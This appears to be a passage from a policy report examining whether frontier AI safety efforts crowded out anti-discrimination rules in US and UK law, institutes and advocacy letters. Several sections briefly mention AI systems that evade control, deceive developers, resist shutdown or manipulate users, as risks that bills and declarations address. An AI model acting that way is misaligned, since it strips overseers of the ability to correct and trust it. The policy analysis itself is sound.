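Such laws can attract strong opposition, as Colorado's did. Its AI Act, SB 24-205, became the first comprehensive state law on AI when Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024. It would have required organisations using high-risk systems to run risk-management programmes, assess the systems' impact and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

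None of this took effect. In August 2025, legislators moved the start date from February to June 2026. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the state from enforcing the law, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then confirmed he would not enforce the law that summer while the new legislation was pending. On 14 May, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the law.

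The law firm DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that Colorado's new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The term "algorithmic discrimination" no longer appears in the law. The law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, and it requires notice, records and human review. It is due to start on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

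Non-discrimination therefore lost the most of the five values, while transparency and accountability remained in weaker form. The rejected applicant whom Deepak P. imagined would at least learn that a program had influenced the decision and could ask a person to review it. She could still sue under ordinary civil rights law, but nobody would have had to check the program for bias before it rejected her.

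CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes broad support from both parties for replacing the law. CFO Dive reports that Polis and other state officials had worried about innovation and competition since the first law passed. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), growing concern about overregulation led to a bipartisan committee of legislators, whose report recommended the new approach. The Trump administration, which had issued an order against state AI laws, added to the pressure. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who had sponsored the 2024 law, also sponsored its replacement.

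None of the reasons they gave involves catastrophic risk. Colorado had no frontier law competing for legislators' time, and nobody proposed one in exchange for the repeal. The timing also counts against the idea that safety displaced these laws. Colorado first postponed its law in August 2025, when safety had been out of favour internationally since the Paris summit, and the Commission proposed the European delay three months later. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates the revival of official interest in AI safety to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Both retreats were well under way by then.

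xAI's conduct does support the critics' suspicions about companies. In July 2025, it signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Nine months later, it sued to block a Colorado law against discrimination. A company can evidently accept rules on catastrophic risk while opposing rules on present harm. But this is only one company, and its acceptance of safety rules did not necessarily help its lawsuit or persuade anyone in Colorado.

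### Vetoes in California and Virginia

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, an AI safety law, on 29 September 2025. Two weeks later, on 13 October, he vetoed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act. That bill would have required employers to tell workers when automated systems were used to make decisions about them, and barred employers from relying on such systems alone to discipline or dismiss anyone. Unions supported the bill, and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it as costly.

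Newsom said he vetoed the workplace bill because it placed unfocused notification duties on businesses that used even harmless tools. One of his objections to California's first bill on catastrophic risk, which he vetoed in 2024, was similar. He said it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of large models. SB 53, which he signed, requires much less of developers. The timing of the workplace veto looks bad for safety's defenders, since a governor who had just signed a prominent AI law could more easily disappoint the unions. But Newsom's objection to rules that also cover low-risk uses is enough to explain why he vetoed both of these broad bills.

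California's workers did gain some protection in 2025. Rules from the state's Civil Rights Council took effect on 1 October, between the signing and the veto. They make clear that the ban on employment discrimination covers automated decisions, and they require employers to keep the relevant data for four years.

In March 2025, Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's, arguing that it would burden the industry and drive away jobs. Virginia had no frontier AI law, so safety legislation can't have taken the bill's place.

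Illinois is the clearest counterexample to the idea that the two kinds of law compete. Since January 2026, it has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants, and required them to tell people when they use it in employment decisions. Six months later, the state enacted the country's strictest frontier AI law and left the employment law in place. The employment law may have survived because it amended the state's existing Human Rights Act and did not require the elaborate risk programmes that Colorado's law did.

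### Civil rights in the federal proposals

The greatest danger to state fairness laws from safety legislation has come from Congress, because a federal law can pre-empt, or override, state laws. A company that dislikes rules on discrimination could therefore support a federal safety law in exchange for the end of state regulation.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a bargain of roughly this kind in a draft they called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would combine federal rules for frontier developers with a three-year pre-emption of state laws on AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

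Critics immediately saw the bill as a threat to rights. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said it "trades away" civil rights and consumer protection laws for nothing, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*, a lawyer at the consumer group Public Citizen complained that the bill did nothing about algorithmic discrimination.

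Haworth's complaint probably overstates the draft's reach. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the pre-emption as focused on state laws that specifically regulate model development. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* found that the draft largely preserved states' authority over how people deploy AI. A state could still have banned employers from using biased software, but it might have lost the power to make developers test a model for bias before release. The EU's Code doesn't guarantee such testing either.

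People who care about safety also disliked the bargain. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its pre-emption of state laws made it "net-negative as written". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government, worried about overregulation, had been fighting states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. In a September letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition that included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Consumer Reports asked senators not to give up strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

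Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the bill would have stopped states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. That would have affected future laws like SB 53 more than future laws like Colorado's AI Act.

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The harm must also come from one of three kinds of event:

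- The model gives help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or a user.

None of these includes discrimination. Neither does the bill's definition of "critical safety incidents", which covers stolen or altered model weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control and deception of the developer. Under the bill, the government would license auditors to assess how well developers reduce catastrophic risk, which the auditors could do fully without checking whether a model treats Black and White users differently.

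By December, the main proposals no longer pre-empted stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside the companies. None of the provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe deals with civil rights or discrimination.

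The sponsors of SAFE AI don't mention civil rights in their announcement either, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). In it, Jacobs names public safety, critical infrastructure and national security as the things at risk. She also calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stronger protections. One part of the proposal might incidentally help people who suffer discrimination. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and depending on the final wording, a court might decide that this covers an AI agent that turns away tenants because of their race.

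The omission of civil rights would be a greater loss if Congress had otherwise been about to act. Since 2019, four years before the pause letter, members have introduced bills to make companies assess automated decisions for bias, and Congress has passed none of them. The frontier bills may still take attention away from a discrimination bill, but the record before 2023 gives little reason to think one would have passed.

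Including civil rights in a bill about models would not be hard. A separate bill in the U.S. Congress on the transparency of foundation models, the broad models that developers use to build other products, would require officials to consult civil rights and consumer advocates when deciding what developers must disclose.

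## Government AI bodies in Britain and the United States

Neither Parliament nor Congress has passed a law on frontier AI, so much depends on what government agencies in both countries choose to test and recommend. Either government can change those choices by announcement, without new legislation. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes within a week of each other in autumn 2023, and in 2025 both governments removed "safety" from their institute's name.

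### Bias in the British institute's early plans

The British body began as a taskforce with £100 million and, according to UKAuthority, an initial focus on public services. It had three jobs: researching safety, finding uses for AI in the public sector, and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the AI Safety Institute took over only the safety research, while the other two jobs stayed in the science department.

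Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised that the institute would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. But the UK government argued in its introduction to the Bletchley Park summit that existing international and domestic processes were the best place to deal with bias and discrimination.

The institute's founding paper was closer to Sunak's promise. "Societal impacts" was one of four testing priorities, alongside misuse, the strength of safeguards and loss of control. The UK government planned to look for bias, discrimination and privacy harms, partly by studying usage data and incident reports after a model's release. It also considered tools for checking training data for bias and a way for the public to report harm. But the institute was not meant to be a regulator, so reporting a harm would not have led to a remedy.

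In February 2024, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described two studies its staff had done on bias. In one, researchers gave image generators prompts from an earlier study, such as "a poor white person". Newer models made better pictures but repeated the stereotypes, and some still produced mostly non-white faces for that prompt.

For the other, the researchers wrote profiles of teenagers and varied only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. A language model, acting as a friend, then recommended a career. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. The researchers chose career advice because it could plausibly affect what the user earns. This is one example, presumably a striking one, so it doesn't show the average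 gap.

Both studies happened because a government that was worried about frontier AI had hired people to test models. So the safety institute added a little to the work on fairness in its first months.

However, bias was already losing prominence. In the same document, the institute set out what it would test before companies released new models. It now described societal impacts as how interacting with AI affects people and what kinds of tasks they use it for, leaving out discrimination. Its follow-up work would focus on psychological effects and on what people come to believe.

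In *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, announced that Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist, would lead the work on societal impacts. He also said that Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in algorithmic fairness whom the institute had named as a research director in October, would collaborate in other ways. Chowdhury's departure is only weak evidence of a preference for safety over fairness, because David Krueger, a safety researcher, left at the same time. Summerfield's appointment fits the turn towards psychology.

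### The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in 2024, announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. A new team would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Kyle also made the economic argument that security would increase public confidence in AI and so speed up its adoption.

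Kyle insisted that the work "won't change". In his written statement to Parliament on the AI Security Institute, he said the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had always had. This claim is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, though it fits the testing plan of February 2024 fairly well. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. He pointed out that the government had earlier promised to tackle these harms through the AI Security Institute, and found it unclear whether the government still had a plan for them.

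In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) replied that other parts of his department dealt with bias. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition for ways of reducing discrimination, and work on AI assurance, which means checking that systems are safe and responsible to use. The government had launched the competition in October 2023 with up to £400,000, far less than the £66 million the institute receives each year, though this comparison leaves out the assurance work. The competition's winners also lacked the institute's access to leading models before release.

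The government's mention of freedom of speech is odd, because the subject had never been among the institute's testing priorities, the nearest of which were disinformation and effects on democracy. The sentence could mean that officials won't police models' output, or that they won't check whether models suppress lawful speech. Kyle told Parliament that the team's work didn't centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which suggests he wanted to rule out policing.

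The Trump administration's views may have influenced Kyle's decision. Three weeks earlier, President Trump had signed an order against "ideological bias" in AI, and on the day of Kyle's announcement, Vice-President Vance accused European governments of retreating from free speech at the same conference. No published document confirms this influence, and Kyle told the committee that the change matched what the public expected of such a body.

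After the renaming, catastrophic risk kept its place as a concern better than bias did. Kyle cited Bengio's 2025 safety report as a warning that the models themselves might cause harm, and said the government must not ignore this. He didn't mention the report's section on bias.

| | Founding paper, November 2023 | Testing plan, February 2024 | Renaming, February 2025 | Later research agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
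| Bias | Among the testing priorities | Two studies, but no mention in the plan for new models | Outside the institute's focus | Not one of the six risk areas |
| Societal impacts | One of four priorities | One of four areas, mainly effects on users | Replaced by crime as the main social concern | Two areas, societal resilience and human influence |
| Freedom of speech | Not a priority, but effects on democracy were | No mention | Outside the institute's focus | Not an area, but manipulation is |
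| Loss of control | One of four priorities | One of four areas | A future risk to take seriously | One area, autonomous systems |

### What the British institute still studies

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* covers six areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The last two continue much of the earlier work on society. The institute's societal resilience team is concerned about chatbots that have influenced young people towards self-harm, AI tools that undermine learning in schools, and failures that could spread through financial services.

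The AI Security Institute's research on human influence examines how AI can manipulate or deceive people. In April 2026, the institute published a paper which found that the phrasing of a user's input affects sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Both subjects concern people's freedom to form their own opinions, so the institute still does some work relevant to free expression despite its disclaimer, but its agenda includes no comparable work on discrimination.

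The AI Security Institute's societal work was still growing in 2026. Its advertisement for a *Research Engineer* post in societal impacts closed on 21 June. *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports that the institute had also given 20 outside projects grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total, to protect critical infrastructure and social systems from AI risks.

A shortage of money is unlikely to explain the loss of bias testing. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, had 23 technical researchers in early 2024 and now reports more than 100. DSIT, the science department, planned to spend £66 million on it in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. Assigning two or three people to bias would have taken few resources from the study of cyberattacks.

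Under the agenda's criteria, staff favour risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI capabilities make much worse, and that a government body is well placed to reduce. Biased career advice could count as widespread, but it fits the criterion on advanced capabilities poorly, much as discrimination did when experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice.

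### The Joint Committee's report

While the institute narrowed its work, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, was examining what protection people in Britain had from AI. It started its inquiry in July 2025, held ten hearings and received more than 70 written submissions. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, concentrates on three rights: equality and non-discrimination, privacy, and an effective remedy.

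The committee had heard about AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and scans faces in public without consent. People often don't know that a system has affected them, which makes its decisions almost impossible to challenge. The law mostly applies to organisations that use AI, and a large developer can pass liability on to a small customer that has no way to find the fault.

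The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) adds that regulators cannot test a system before its release or stop the release. The AI Security Institute can test models in advance, but only with the companies' agreement, because it has no statutory power. So even if the institute took up bias again, it could not make a developer fix what it found.

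The committee asked for a dedicated AI bill and a single independent regulator. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including prior approval for high-risk systems, duties on everyone in the supply chain, and a ban on software that infers people's emotions. The committee also wanted Britain to give full effect to the Council of Europe's AI convention, which it has signed but not ratified.

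The committee also recommended a measure that safety campaigners might have proposed, a ban on developing very powerful systems, including superintelligence, that risk very serious harm and could "evade effective human control". Its reason was the risk to human rights. Two months later, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety and security. This committee did not treat safety and rights as rivals either. It included inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in British policy, and asked for a framework of digital rights alongside a duty on developers to prevent harm.

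The Joint Committee said the government had neglected rights because it had focused on growth, although it had taken important steps against some risks, "especially around national security". In Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights*, witnesses to the inquiry likewise blame a reluctance to regulate.

Another witness, in a UK Parliament transcript, came closer to complaining that safety crowds out other concerns. The witness objected that the government's plan for AI opportunities never mentions human rights, and expected its promised AI bill to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT. The government had reportedly described the bill's subject as "tomorrow's models, not today's". Such a bill could have taken up parliamentary time that a broader one needed. However, ministers promised legislation on the most powerful models in July 2024 and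 had still not introduced it when the committee reported in September 2026, so safety campaigners were also waiting for their law.

### The joint letter of December 2026

The government's reply to the committee was due by 14 November. It had not been published by 1 December, when ten people from organisations including Big Brother Watch, Privacy International and Action for Race Equality wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. In the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), they worry that the silence reflects an approach that "systematically overlooks" AI's implications for human rights. Their examples include systems that have led to Black people being refused housing and welfare, and the use of AI without proper scrutiny in decisions about refugees.

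They asked for a bill with five minimum elements:

- duties on everyone involved in making and using AI
- a ban on uses that are incompatible with human rights
- an independent regulator with enough power and money
- ratification of the Council of Europe's convention
- no exemptions that would weaken the protection of rights

A delay of 17 days is weak evidence of neglect, since governments often answer committees late. The longer record supports the signatories better. They contrasted the missing reply with the priority ministers give the AI industry, citing an October spending package. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the package's aims as spreading AI's opportunities to every postcode, expanding British AI firms and keeping the country safe from threats. The signatories did not blame AI safety for the neglect of rights.

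### The American institute and its partners

The American institute had less money than the British one: Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024. The Biden administration placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes voluntary technical standards.

NIST was already treating safety and fairness together. Its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, lists both safety and fairness "with harmful bias managed" among the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A companion guide from July 2024 covers 12 risks of generative AI, including harmful bias and help with making weapons. NIST counted worse performance in some languages as a form of harmful bias.

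Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. In early March, NIST sent a new agreement to the outside researchers who worked with the institute. Will Knight's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’ From Powerful Models* (Wired, 2025) reports that the agreement dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST wanted from its partners. The old agreement had encouraged researchers to work on the problem of models discriminating by gender, race, age or wealth. The new one asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" to promote human flourishing and economic competitiveness. It also asked one group to develop tests that would strengthen America's position in AI.

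NIST also removed work on labelling synthetic content and tracing where content comes from, although both sides of the 2023 dispute over the pause letter had supported watermarks. The agreement covers what outside partners should contribute, so it is not a full record of what the institute's own staff tested, but the revision is very hard to read as a victory of safety over fairness.

In June 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and said such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI would still test models for what he called demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems and defend American companies against burdensome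 rules abroad. Much of the work on frontier safety, unlike work on discrimination, could continue under the heading of national security.

### The Action Plan and the order on "woke AI"

The White House published *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan, on 23 July 2025. The plan calls for American AI to dominate the world market and describes regulation as an obstacle. It also calls for frontier models to protect free speech and give answers that reflect truth instead of "social engineering agendas". For this reason, it directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from its risk framework.

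The instruction doesn't name fairness or harmful bias, so NIST could follow it fully and still keep fairness as one of the seven characteristics. The framework's references to DEI include advice on who should take part in managing AI risks. Deleting that advice would weaken the case for including people from different backgrounds, which is part of cultural diversity. The framework is voluntary, but laws can give it legal force. Colorado's repealed AI law, for example, would have helped companies that followed the framework defend themselves in court.

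The plan still supported safety research. It recommended investing in work to understand how models function, control them and make them robust, and it asked CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. In July, safety advocates therefore regained some of what they had lost in March.

On the same day, Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for the large language models that federal agencies buy. The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. The "ideological neutrality" principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet the second principle by disclosing, for example, its system prompt, the standing instructions it gives a model. The order may therefore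 increase transparency, at least for the agencies buying the models.

Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" called DEI an "existential threat to reliable AI", borrowing a term from people who fear that AI could cause human extinction. Domino and Weedon complain that policymakers sometimes use "explicitly partisan language" about AI risk, and the order's title is a good example.

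### Free speech as an argument against work on bias

Developers adjust their models to reduce bias, and the administration argues that these adjustments can make a model distort facts or refuse lawful requests to fit a contested political view. The order's main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The administration regards any federal guidance that encourages such adjustments as censorship, because officials would be using private companies to promote some opinions and suppress others. Its remedy is to withdraw the guidance and buy only neutral models.

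Checking AI models for political slant is a reasonable way to protect free expression. A model that refuses to state one side of a political argument restricts what its users can read, and Bengio's 2025 report includes evidence that biased models can shift people's political opinions. In 2024, Google itself called Gemini's historically inaccurate images unacceptable.

But "bias" here can mean either a slant in what a model says about politics or history, or unequal treatment, as when a program ranks the same CV lower because the name on it sounds Black. Correcting the unequal treatment doesn't censor anyone, because the program isn't expressing an opinion. The free speech argument is much stronger against adjusting what a chatbot may say than against testing a hiring tool, yet NIST's new agreement removed wording that covered both.

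The administration would reply that it also opposes discrimination, since the order lists discrimination by race or sex as part of what is wrong with DEI. The disagreement is over what counts as discrimination. Many fairness researchers compare results between groups, so they are suspicious of a tool that rejects far more Black applicants than White ones, even if nobody intended the disparity. The administration thinks such comparisons push companies to treat individuals differently by race to even out the results. In a December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump claimed that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results.

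Making neutrality a condition of federal contracts requires officials to decide which judgements are ideological, and the order already lists "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" among them. A company that wants to keep its federal customers might avoid those subjects in the model it sells to everyone else. That would be government pressure on speech, which the administration set out to prevent.

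### What continued in Washington

Some work on social harms continued under new descriptions. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It tested the models' security and performance, and whether they repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models did so about four times as often as the American models. The evaluation concerned political bias and free expression, though it also served American competition with China.

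Federal agencies also kept rules on their own use of AI. In April 2025, the White House budget office told them to test systems that significantly affect people's rights or access to services, assess the effects on civil rights and privacy, and give people a way to appeal. It dropped the Biden administration's separate requirement to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. Someone wrongly refused a benefit by a federal AI system can therefore still appeal, which is the core of accountability, but the agency has less reason to notice if the system refuses one group more often than another.

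### Security in London, politics in Washington

Britain offers better evidence for the critics than the United States does, because its institute planned work on bias in its 2023 founding paper and officials later dropped it. However, the institute made that plan under the name of safety, and the work officially ended when the focus changed to security. The institute's work had already drifted towards psychological effects while "safety" was still in its name, so a narrow idea of safety may have started the shift away from bias that security policy completed. The two influences are difficult to separate because both give priority to severe harms from the most capable models. The desire for commercial growth better explains why ministers have not taken up the Joint Committee's wider agenda, which would put new duties on companies across the economy.

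In the United States, political opposition to DEI is the most convincing explanation for why fairness lost its place, followed by competition with China. Frontier safety was dropped in the same revision and came back only where it served national security. The administration's campaign against DEI also extended well beyond AI. In April 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing, as far as the law allows, rules that treat unequal results between groups as discrimination, including in hiring and lending. That order would have weakened the legal case for testing algorithms for bias even if no one in government had worried about superintelligent AI.

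## Open letters and coalitions of advocates

Campaigners write their own demands, so their open letters are good evidence of whether safety and rights advocates behave as rivals. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four letters published between July and October 2026. Jason Pielemeier directs the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which helped organise one of them.

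### Four letters and their signatories

Employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July, with support from two non-profits. In September, the AI Evaluator Forum (2026), a network of organisations that test AI systems, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. In October, researchers at two American think tanks, Brookings and the Council on Foreign Relations, published *Trust Needs Evidence*. The same month, MAP-AI, a joint project of CCG and GNI, published *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*.

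| Letter | Signatories by November 2026 | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies | American support for an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research |
| *Minimum Conditions* | More than 200 academics, campaigners and evaluators | Independent evaluators inside every frontier company, free to publish what they find |
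| *Trust Needs Evidence* | 141 academics, civil society leaders, company staff and officials | Third-party evaluation, with standards that make results comparable between countries |
| *Centering Human Rights* | 84 academics, organisations and technical experts, mostly from the Global Majority | AI rules based on human rights law and made through open processes |

Pielemeier found that all four letters responded at least partly to the rapid growth of AI capabilities and treated independent oversight as essential. All but the employees' letter also called for shared standards.

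This agreement on oversight is quite general. The employees say a slowdown would give the world time to strengthen oversight. To the evaluators, oversight means giving outsiders the same access as senior staff. MAP-AI also calls for oversight of governments, so that officials who enforce AI rules have to respect due process.

Pielemeier calls the number of people who signed more than one letter relatively small and blames a "critical lack of stakeholder coordination". He has an interest in this diagnosis, since MAP-AI exists to bring such groups together. Eligibility rules also explain some of the separation, because only employees of frontier companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, which excluded academics and campaigners. The small overlap suggests separate networks, similar to those Roytburg and Miller found among researchers, but it doesn't show that people who signed one letter oppose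 the others.

### Employees and rights groups

The employees wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They wanted the US government to help create the means to slow down, because no company or country will do so alone, but they were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

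They didn't mention human rights, discrimination or culture. The closest they came was "emerging risks", a phrase Bengio's team also used for the scope of the 2026 safety report that left out bias. Nate Soares of MIRI, an institute that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that the phrase could mean either models that already hack other companies or future machines that replace humanity. A biased hiring tool fits neither meaning. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Soares in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and wise because it attracted more signatures.

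The signatories were a small minority of staff. According to a count Mowshowitz quotes from the day of publication, they made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. But they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the text. The text is therefore better evidence of what the companies' leaders would publicly support than of a revolt by their workers.

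MAP-AI's signatories welcomed the concerns of company leaders and employees, but wrote that these should "reinforce, rather than displace," attention to the harms that others have documented for years. They listed discriminatory outputs, the exploitation of data workers, environmental damage, surveillance and unlawful military uses. They evidently thought displacement was a danger but not inevitable. They also wanted companies to commit to international standards on business and human rights, and to GNI's own principles.

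The two sets of demands are partly compatible. MAP-AI warned governments not to let urgency get in the way of open, democratic lawmaking, and slower AI development would leave more time for that process. But the employees addressed one government, and an agreement between the United States and China could meet their demands without giving most of MAP-AI's signatories any say. MAP-AI preferred several coordinated initiatives to a comprehensive treaty with a single global regulator, and called for the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue to build agreement on the basic issues.

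### Evaluators from both camps

*Minimum Conditions* has a more mixed list of signatories than the other letters whose signatories are discussed here. Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Daniel Kokotajlo, who have all warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, signed it. So did Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, and the fairness specialist Rumman Chowdhury. Seth Lazar, who with Nelson had criticised the technical approach to safety in 2023, also signed.

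The signatories could agree because the letter is about procedure. They wanted evaluators to have no significant commercial ties to the companies they examine, to keep control of what they publish, and to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits. They also wanted companies to admit several evaluators, covering "a range of priority risk areas". None of this requires the signatories to decide whether pathogens matter more than discrimination. Early users of the forum's related standard have worked on mental health as well as frontier risks.

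The choice of priority areas could still leave fairness out. That month, CDT warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people. CDT's chief technologist, Miranda Bogen, signed *Minimum Conditions* anyway, so she presumably thought the risk was manageable.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that many of the forum's members are independent. He points to their ties with AI companies and to money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much of the work on existential risk. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the non-profit Guidelight and previously worked for OpenAI and a philanthropic organisation. Hedley signed *Minimum Conditions* and Guidelight supported *Pacing the Frontier*,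 so at least one organiser connects the two letters.

If evaluators depend on funders who care most about extinction, they may test for catastrophic risks first, even though the letter would let them test for bias. But funding and career histories are indirect evidence, and a list of the tests these organisations run would be more useful. Bak-Coleman also calls claims that AI is poised to destroy humanity "crank", so he is not neutral about the evaluators' work. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that others had also attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism.

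### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, promoted a much broader text in March 2026. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles, and more than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed it.

The signatories want governments to prohibit superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely. They also want off-switches for powerful systems and a ban on designs that can replicate themselves or resist shutdown.

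The principles are just as specific about present harms. They call for companies to test chatbots for effects on suicidal thoughts before release, label content that people could mistake for human work, and accept legal liability for defects. One principle covers both kinds of harm by proposing criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for catastrophic harm.

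The declaration addresses much of what Gebru and colleagues said was missing in 2023. It would let people delete their data from training sets, and it contains principles on labelling and monopolies. It does not mention the workers who label data for AI companies.

Of the five values that critics defend, the declaration covers accountability most fully, giving it a whole chapter. Transparency appears several times, and one principle protects freedom of speech, religious practice and association. None of the 33 principles addresses discrimination or cultural and linguistic diversity. The AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, supported the spirit of the declaration but added its own statement, warning of "discriminatory" outcomes and asking for protection of workers' civil rights.

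The breadth of the coalition may explain the gap better than its interest in superintelligence does. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Both could accept a principle about protecting children from manipulative chatbots, but one about unequal results between racial groups would have been harder to agree on while the US president was campaigning against DEI. If breadth is the reason, any very broad American coalition is less likely to address discrimination, whether or not its members worry about extinction.

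Signing also does not imply support for every principle. The Future of Life Institute says only that signatories agree with "the spirit of" the principles, so their signatures do not show that Bannon supports each of the data rights or that Rice supports the ban on legal personhood for AI.

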